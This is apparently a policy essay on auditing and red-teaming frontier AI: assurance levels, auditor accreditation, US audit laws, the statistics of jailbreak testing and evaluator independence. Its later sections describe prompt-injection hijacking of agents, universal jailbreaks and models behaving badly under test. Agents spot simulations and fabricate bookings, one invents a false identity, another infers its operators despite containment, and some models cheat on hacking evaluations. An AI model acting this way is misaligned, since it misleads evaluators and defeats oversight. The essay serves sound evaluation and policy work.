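At level 2, moderate assurance, the auditor examines one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The auditor gets partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of the company's computing use, and reports of past incidents. Adversarial testing is most prominent at this level. The red team carries out extensive attacks aimed at particular weaknesses, with every safeguard removed if necessary. It also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model under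 test is the one customers use. The auditor still has to trust that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying.

Level 3, high assurance, covers everything the company does. Several auditors have full access to the models, can interview anyone relevant, and review major decisions as managers make them. Software monitors for changes in the models' behaviour and for training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. The paper describes no new kind of red teaming at this level, presumably because the attacks from level 2 continue. Anyone relying on the audit must trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

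Level 4, very high assurance, is for people who think the company would cheat if it could. Separately chosen teams would inspect its buildings at short notice, break open sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Red teams would attack the auditors' own equipment, for example by faking its records or running a hidden model without setting off the monitors. The auditors would still have to assume that nobody had invented a completely new way to evade them or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. The authors have arms control in mind and suggest that the United States and China might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

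| Level | How long the work takes | Rough cost | When the authors thought it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
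| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

The authors stress that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A developer might count as leading if, for example, it had in the past year made a system that was within three months of the best.

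### Why nobody can yet rule out deception

In January 2026 the paper judged level 3 to be very difficult at best and level 4 to be infeasible, partly because auditors at these levels have to know that nothing important is missing. An employee can turn off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper's main proposal for detecting hidden training is compute accounting, which tracks how a company's chips have been used, so that a large secret training run would show up as unexplained chip time. This is technically hard, and methods for proving what a chip was used for are still at the research stage.

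A second reason is that the evidence most likely to convince an outsider is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution. They let a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but they need too much computing power to be practical at scale. AISI and Anthropic have tested software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems that weren't in production.

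Auditors also have to keep monitoring the company, because their findings may stop being true within days. They could work inside the company, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the most important banks. Amodei's November proposal to place evaluators inside frontier labs is similar. The authors think companies could start level 3 trials with embedded staff and strict vetting, since neither needs new technology, although these methods would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

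### Who would audit the auditors

More thorough audits are useful only if the auditors are good, so Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. Everyone would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, and evaluating what models can do. An organisation could gain accreditation based on its qualified staff and its quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help train them.

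This combines Britain's interest in individuals with Singapore's accreditation of firms, and is probably better than either alone. But the suggested endorsements don't include red teaming. The closest are cybersecurity and capability evaluation, and someone could be good at both but not very good at using prompts to get past a model's safeguards.

The authors want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit body that could pay higher salaries than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and withdraw their credentials. To keep it independent, its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing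 industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove members.

One inspection method they suggest would suit adversarial testing especially well. The oversight body could give a second auditor the same access as the first and have it repeat the audit. If the first red team found nothing in a month and the second got through the safeguards in an afternoon, the body would have good evidence that the first team's testing was inadequate. Singapore's published criteria for AI TAP do not include a check like this.

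The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a different body, which would fund evaluators as well as accredit them. Some auditors also want supervision. Responding to an accord on AI that the White House reached in November 2026, Desai asked who audits the auditors. Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argued that the accord needs rules for auditors, because a credible market would stop careless ones from undercutting careful ones. Careless red-teaming firms could undercut careful ones in the same way.

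### American laws on independent verifiers

American legislators have mostly worked with a looser idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with some form of official approval to assess AI systems. Fathom, an organisation where one of Brundage's co-authors works, has promoted the idea. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a version in which companies could volunteer for IVO certification in return for some protection from liability.

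California considered a generous form of that bargain. Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

Legislators dropped that presumption before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An audit therefore gives a developer some evidence to show a court, and perhaps a selling point with customers. This limited protection seems about right while nobody knows how good the audits will be. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

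The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. A company may pay the IVO that assesses it if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell "covered" audits. SB 813 defines these as audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a firm that only jailbreaks chatbots may not have to register. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept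 such a job only during the audit, which is much weaker than the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want. For a 2025 version of the bill, the agency estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

Illinois has gone further than California or New York by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, offered input on the bill's wording. California is working out who should be allowed to conduct audits.

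The first draft of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licence for IVOs, according to LegiList's *SB 384* (2026). The version that passed, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, only orders a study of whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The study was due by 1 November 2026, and the Transparency Coalition thinks a licensing bill could follow early in 2027.

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, the director of CAISI would license and oversee IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would need an audit twice a year, and the IVOs, not the developers, would get a liability shield (IAPP's *A view from DC*). Developers would benefit because the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three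 years, as ML Strategies notes. Trahan's office has since published the text of a separate FRONTIER Act, dated 22 July. Neither had become law by late October.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

An auditor also needs something to check a company against. Where the law sets few detailed standards, the obvious choice is the company's published safety framework for managing catastrophic risks.

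Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They found that the frameworks largely lacked independent oversight. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, even though internal auditors work for the company and are much less of a threat to it than outsiders. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling a senior executive responsible for risk.

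Many frameworks were also vaguely worded. They said that the company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". An auditor can hardly find that a company broke a commitment like that. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more than it promises. They also date from 2025, and developers that signed the European Code have since taken on firmer duties towards external evaluators. The researchers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and two of them also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two papers are not independent of each other. But the study also shows that developers could do better using existing practices, since a company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion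 would have scored 54 per cent.

### Cost, staff and secrets

Cost is the weakest objection to whole-company audits, at least for large developers. California's frontier law places its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and a level 1 audit at the top of the estimated range would cost about 0.1 per cent of that. Staff time spent answering questions may cost more. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits will always cost something and that careful developers would be at a disadvantage if rivals skipped them. They want governments to require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence, and to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, to make clear which risks are covered. Neither measure would have much effect on a developer that sells nothing yet, so they also discuss a legal duty for companies above some threshold.

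The shortage of auditors is more serious. A level 3 audit would occupy several teams for years at each company, and AISI, the European AI Office and the developers themselves are all trying to hire the same people. Independence rules shrink the pool further, because many experts own shares in a frontier developer. The authors would ban such holdings only for lead auditors and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They would also train academics, let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs, and have large professional firms subcontract to specialists. These ideas are sensible but will take time, and subcontracting only redistributes the existing experts.

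Some auditors may also avoid the riskiest systems because a developer could sue them over a critical report. The authors suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as it doesn't create a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

On trade secrets, they reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, penetration testers and possible buyers under strict controls. This is persuasive for levels 1 and 2, but less so for level 3, where an auditor who also worked for a rival would know a great deal about both companies.

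### The risk of a paper exercise

Companies that have to pass an audit will work towards whatever the auditor measures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

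Brundage and colleagues would address this danger by fixing the goals of an audit but letting auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something odd. They also want to keep loosely structured red teaming, because it finds failures that a standard procedure would miss. An oversight body that repeats audits would make it riskier for auditors to do superficial work.

These are good answers to lazy auditing, but they don't help an honest auditor who has to check a company against a vague framework. The authors acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards and mostly require developers to have some kind of policy. An auditor could do months of excellent work and truthfully report that a company had kept its commitments, even if those commitments required very little.

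The Obernolte-Trahan plan would deal with this by having CAISI decide how much risk is acceptable, with advice from national security agencies and outside experts. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, supports the plan. It calls the plan a "crash test of the products themselves" and contrasts it with an audit of whether a lab kept its word. The standard would be firmer, but a crash test of products could miss stolen weights or a badly run internal experiment, which are among the main reasons for auditing the whole company.

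## What a red-team result can and cannot show

Accrediting red teams assumes that competent testers will reach similar conclusions about the same system, just as two competent laboratories will measure similar damage when they crash the same model of car into the same barrier at the same speed. If competent testers reached very different conclusions about the same chatbot, a bank using the chatbot would learn little from knowing that its testers were competent.

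Sceptics reply that a red team searches for flaws, whereas a crash laboratory takes measurements. A successful search proves that a flaw exists, and anyone can check it by repeating the attack, but an unsuccessful one shows only that this team didn't find a flaw in the time it had. The sceptics' best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering models released up to October 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A clean report from another red team on any of those models would have missed a serious flaw.

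The best argument for accreditation is that a red team can measure how much effort an attack takes, and that competent teams should mostly agree on which systems are hard to break. This argument doesn't require a red team to prove that a system is safe. Laboratories already rate safes by how many minutes they resist experts with specified tools, and a jeweller can use that rating to choose a safe without assuming it is unbreakable.

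### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers attack the bank's agent 300 times and fail every time. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance, *p*, of succeeding. The chance of 300 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* were 1 per cent, this chance would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and a higher *p* would make it lower still. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same bound when every attempt fails.

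If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can try 200 times will succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The true rate could be much lower than 1 per cent, or even zero, but 300 clean attempts are too few to show that. To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with 200 tries has no more than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 11,700 clean attempts, or roughly 58 for every try the attacker gets. Software might run that many overnight, which a human team could not do. For the same reason, China's pass marks are weak evidence of resistance to persistent attackers.

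Even these figures overstate what most red teams have shown, because their attempts are seldom independent. A tester who thinks of ten ideas and words each one thirty ways has made 300 attempts, but if the wording hardly matters, they amount to only about ten independent attempts. If all ten ideas fail, the upper bound on the share of such ideas that work is about 26 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker will use the same kinds of attack as the tester. A real attacker studies each refusal, drops what isn't working and puts more effort into what nearly worked, so their two-hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first.

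### Old attacks, new attacks and repeated attempts

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much this matters. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, an open testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging workspace and a bank. In each test, an agent gets a legitimate task and encounters data containing hostile instructions, like the receipt uploaded to the bank's agent. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

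CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the workspace tasks. They measured these attacks on tasks they had held back, so they couldn't get a high score just by tailoring an attack to the tasks they had practised on. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company that runs an agent.

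A laboratory could have run the old attack ten thousand times and reported 11 per cent with a small margin of error, and the figure would still have been a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations out of date, so neither percentage describes a current product. But the reason for the gap still applies, because developers can train new models to resist any attack that has been public for long enough.

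In another experiment, CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times on five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded in every case. The most likely explanation is that some combinations of task and attack often work while others hardly ever do, even when repeated. So the formula behind the 87 per cent figure can overstate what an attacker gains by repeating one attack and understate what they gain by inventing a better one.

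The five tasks also ranged in severity, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A single average hides these differences, so the bank should ask for separate rates for leaking an address and for refunding money.

### How long experts need

AISI's comparison of two models comes closer to the rating for safes. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer requests about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes. The second, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The final attacks worked about equally well, so a pass-or-fail test would have given both models the same result.

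The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement. That is fair for these two models, but it isn't a general rate of progress. The expert beat the first model with a weakness that was already public and had to invent a new attack for the second, so the ratio depends partly on what other people had already published. The ratio also comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could be much easier to jailbreak for other harmful requests, and that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

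A clean report should therefore read something like "three specialists with this much access failed to break this version in 40 hours". This gives a lower limit on the effort that such a team would need. If the report leaves out the testers' skill, access and hours, the bank can't tell this result from that of a junior consultant who stopped after a few hours. FAR.AI's leaderboard is useful because it compares how much effort it takes to defeat each model's safeguards.

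Expert hours are not a stable measure of how hard a system is to break, though, because a later attacker may need much less skill and time once somebody has built a tool that automates the work. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

More recent tests suggest that the strongest safeguards have improved. Testers searched for a long time for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and did not find one. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks had become hard to find in that model, but much weaker evidence about narrow bypasses.

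### What 272,000 attacks showed

Few companies could pay for a search as large as the one Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised with AISI, CAISI and several frontier developers. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reported in March that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. To succeed, they had to make an agent do something harmful without its user noticing. The agents included some that wrote code and others that operated computers, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The participants succeeded against every model at least once.

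The failure of every model gives the sceptics some support, but a large enough competition will nearly always produce that result unless some model is close to perfect. This competition averaged about 21,000 attempts per model. With that many independent attempts, a model that gave way only once in 5,000 would still have about a 98 per cent chance of breaking at least once.

The differences between models are more informative. CAISI found that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and was not consistently related to their capability. Using data from an earlier competition, AISI similarly found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). A bank therefore shouldn't assume that the most capable model is also the most secure.

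Competition success rates also need careful interpretation. A participant may reuse a successful attack on another task, which raises the count of successes without revealing a new flaw. Participants may also spend more time on models they expect to beat. The rates are good for spotting large differences between models, but they don't predict how often a particular criminal would succeed.

After the competition, researchers tried attacks developed against one model on the others. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. An accreditor should therefore want to know which systems an applicant has beaten, as well as how many. A firm that can break a well-defended model probably has methods that would work on many products, while a firm that has only broken weak ones may have little to offer a client with good defences.

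### When national institutes test the same systems

Governments have tried to find out how far test results depend on who runs the test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise involving institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. One part tested whether two agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were openly malicious, some hid malicious instructions in ordinary data, and some were innocent but easy to handle unsafely.

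The larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23 per cent. Each model was tested once per language on 156 tasks, which gives each language score a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points. The results show that the larger model was safer overall, but they are too imprecise to rank languages whose scores differ by only a few points. Singapore ran the main tests while the other participants mostly translated and graded, so the exercise didn't show whether nine institutes working separately would have got the same results.

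In a second part, on hacking ability, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on the same sets of hacking puzzles. They ran each puzzle ten times and varied the conditions. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else they examined. Changing the instructions to the agent or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. On the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57 per cent of the puzzles, and the other model did so on 49 per cent. A laboratory that ran each puzzle once could easily get a different list of solved puzzles if it repeated the test the next day. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

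The most direct check on agreement between laboratories came in June 2026, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The Singaporean and Korean institutes together designed twelve office tasks, such as arranging a meeting without sending the other company confidential notes. Both tested the same three agents, with the same scoring criteria and the same language model as judge, but each built its own testing software and simulated workplace. They ran every task ten times per agent and counted how often the agent completed the whole task correctly without mishandling any data.

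| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues concluded that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even on the same tasks, but the table is more encouraging for accreditation than that suggests. In five of the six comparisons, the institutes' results were within five percentage points of each other, and on this measure they would have ranked the agents in the same order. The exception was Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the results differed by 23 points, more than chance would normally produce with 60 runs each. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 50 per cent, Model B would have passed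 in Singapore and failed in Korea.

The institutes agreed less on other measures. When they counted only how many steps an agent completed correctly, Singapore ranked Model B first on Korea's tasks, while Korea ranked Model A first. This may be partly because Singapore excluded runs that reached a time or step limit.

These tasks involved no attacker. The institutes agreed in advance on what the agents would do and what would count as a failure, whereas a red team has to invent its own attacks. Two red teams would therefore probably agree less closely than Singapore and Korea did. Neither exercise had separate teams attack the same system with the same budget and compare their findings, which would be the best test of the assumption behind accreditation.

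### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In the Singaporean and Korean tests, an agent booking a flight ran into trouble with the website. It reasoned that it was in a demonstration, made up a reservation and put the flights in the user's calendar. Such cases were rare and appeared in only one of the twelve tasks, which required using a fairly complicated website.

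A model that recognises a test can look safer or more dangerous than it is. It might refuse a harmful request because it suspects that somebody is watching, or comply because it thinks nothing is real. In the 2025 exercise, one agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while explaining that people should use such simulations responsibly. The testers counted at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed to recognise that its surroundings were simulated.

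The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used software to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and behaved differently. This is reassuring about the models of 2025, but the software could only examine what the models wrote down. AISI had also confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to.

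Hiding a test from the agent being tested is getting harder. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent confined to the institute's research platform had worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together some of the institute's recent research, despite measures intended to prevent this. A small private tester will probably find it even harder to build a convincing imitation of a bank. Testing a copy of the bank's real system would help, as would comparing the agent's behaviour in the test with records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

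Models can also cheat. In July 2026, AISI said it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An earlier review by CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking puzzle by looking up the solution online, and one in which o3 did. Counting these as successes would overstate the models' hacking ability. A tester has to read the record of what an agent did, because nobody can tell from the final score how the agent achieved it.

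### Who decides whether an attack worked

After software has run thousands of attacks, testers often use another language model to judge which ones succeeded. In the 2025 exercise, one judge model disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judge models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, a judge model recorded an outright refusal even though its own written assessment described the agent starting to carry out a malicious task.

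The human graders also disagreed. Some passed or failed nearly everything, while others preferred to mark difficult cases as impossible to assess. The graders had to decide, for example, whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Adding graders won't settle a question like that unless somebody first decides what the agent should do.

The Singaporean and Korean institutes did much better by asking narrower questions. Their judge had to decide whether an email contained an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 99.3 per cent of the individual criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6 per cent in Korea's. Complete agreement on a run was less common because each run had many criteria. In Singapore's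 sample, it occurred in 91.7 per cent of runs.

The remaining disagreements could matter. In one case, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing secrets, but it read only the titles. The judge passed it for protecting the secrets, but the human reviewer thought the test hadn't happened, since the agent never opened the files that contained them. Red teams face the same problem when an agent seems to resist an attack but is just not capable enough to follow the attacker's instructions. A more capable model in the same product might follow them successfully.

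Grading errors distort results most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose an attack really works 2 per cent of the time, and the judge catches every success but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the failures. About a third of the reported successes would be false. If the judge instead misses one real success in five, 300 attempts with no recorded success would give an upper bound on the success rate of about 1.25 per cent, not 1 per cent. Testers can correct for such errors only if they have measured them.

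NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. NAAIMES is the international network that organises the joint exercises, and its ten members include AISI, CAISI and the EU. This was its first best-practice guide for outside evaluators. The advice would suit red teams well, but the guide expressly excludes red teaming, most tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. Starting with the easier part of the job is sensible, but it leaves the guide of limited use to anyone accrediting red teams.

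### Changes after the test

A test result can also go out of date. Under AI TAP's stated limits, a result does not cover changes made after the test, and those changes can make a product more secure as well as less. If the developer has since blocked the jailbreaks that a red team found, the old report makes the product look worse than it is.

The software around a model can change what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in late 2024 the best outside software for turning models into agents raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent compared with a basic setup. AISI's staff later spent two weeks improving the setup for their own hacking tests and gained nearly 10 percentage points with the same model. An institute that tests a model before release can therefore underestimate what customers will get it to do six months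 later.

The right limit on computing also changes over time. In the 2025 joint exercise, agents' results barely improved beyond about a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By mid-2026, UK AISI was reporting that higher limits changed both agents' measured ability and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. A laboratory that kept the old limit because an official exercise had once found it sufficient would now underestimate newer models.

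Attackers improve even when the product doesn't change. The bank could freeze every part of its agent and still be less secure next year because somebody has published a new attack technique. The date of a red-team report therefore matters nearly as much as the version number of the product it tested.

### What standards and comparisons could repair

Two technical specifications in preparation deal with some of these problems. ISO describes one of them, TS 42119-7, as guidance on red teaming for every type of AI system. It will cover terms, risks, possible routes of attack, and how to plan and carry out the work and document and report findings. Buyers could compare reports much more easily if it required testers to state their attack budget, the number of attempts, the exact version tested, the stopping rule and the judge's error rate.

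Singapore's proposal for TS 42119-8, on systems that take in and produce text, has more ambitious aims. ISO/IEC says standardisation would let companies assess quality in "consistent and reproducible ways" and compare the results. But the document will not set technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. That is understandable, because a number that suits a recipe chatbot would be far too small for an agent that moves money, and any fixed number would soon be out of date. Without a minimum, though, one firm could make 50 attempts and another 50,000, and both would be following the specification. A compromise would be to require testers to justify their number by the potential harm and by how many tries a real attacker would get.

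The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data. Most AI red teams work within the same limit, but the bank would need other tests for the rest of its system. ISO says a working group has already written a draft.

Comparing laboratories could show an accreditor how well each team finds flaws, which good reporting rules can't. An organiser could set several teams a practical exam, something AI TAP's published description lacks, by planting flaws of varying difficulty in a copy of something like the bank's agent and giving every team the same access and number of days. It would then measure what share of the planted flaws each team found, how many false alarms it raised, and whether the teams agreed about which flaws were serious. The organiser would have to keep the flaws secret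 and replace them regularly, because a team that had heard about the last round would otherwise score better in the next than its skill warranted.

Secrecy also makes it harder to compare work on real products. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a post in which Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold details of jailbreaks that others could misuse. A public report may therefore omit the details a second laboratory would need to repeat the attack. A national institute could receive these details in confidence and check whether another team can reproduce the finding.

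Comparing two red teams' findings can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one red team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain undiscovered. If only three were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 undiscovered.

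This method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be quite true, because red teams read the same research and tend to find the same easy flaws first. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of remaining flaws too low. Even so, a small overlap would be a useful warning to the bank that one clean report, however good the firm, doesn't justify letting the agent issue refunds without human approval.

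## Who chooses, pays and admits the testers, and how they keep tests contained

Comparing two red teams' findings in this way assumes that both teams wanted to find flaws. A team that hopes for repeat business from the company it is testing may not look very hard, and no statistical method can correct for that.

A bank that hires testers for its customer-service agent has little reason to want an easy test, because it will lose money if the agent pays out false refunds. A conflict of interest arises when other people rely on the report, because the company that hires the testers then gains from a favorable result. For example, the bank may want to show the report to a regulator, or a developer may want to reassure the public about a new model.

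*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The government had officially recognized these agencies, but that did not remove their incentive to be lenient.

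### What the developer controls

A developer usually chooses the testers, sets their deadline, decides what they can see and reads the report before anyone else. The developer can influence the result at each of these steps without asking the testers to write anything untrue.

A short deadline can make a model look much safer than it is, because a red team with only a few days will mostly use attacks it already has. In CAISI's hijacking tests, newly invented attacks worked far more often than old ones. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

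Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of an engagement in unusual detail. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. They get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

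Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models. In return, it can reveal which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The board's safety committee gets the full version.

OpenAI is covering the cost of computing, equipment and desks but pays Transluce no fee. That removes one conflict of interest, but Transluce still wants access that OpenAI controls. The two plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A nonprofit that needs access to AI companies for its work may be as reluctant to offend them as a firm that depends on their fees.

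The right to describe restrictions publicly has already been useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it an essential part of a separate deal for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to determine whether the models could act against users.

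In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors but thinks it is backing away from Altman's pledge.

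In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR staff were beginning to get access much like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic chose METR, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement.

Developers have reasons for wanting some control over testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that the company lacks. A developer probably knows best what expertise it lacks, and it would be reckless to give people access to an unreleased model without checking them first. This justifies security screening, but not letting the developer make the final decision on what evidence the testers need.

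The ban on publishing results about internal models is also hard to defend on safety grounds, although it protects commercial secrets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but the summer's incidents involving unreleased models support the argument.

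### Separating the choice of tester from the payment

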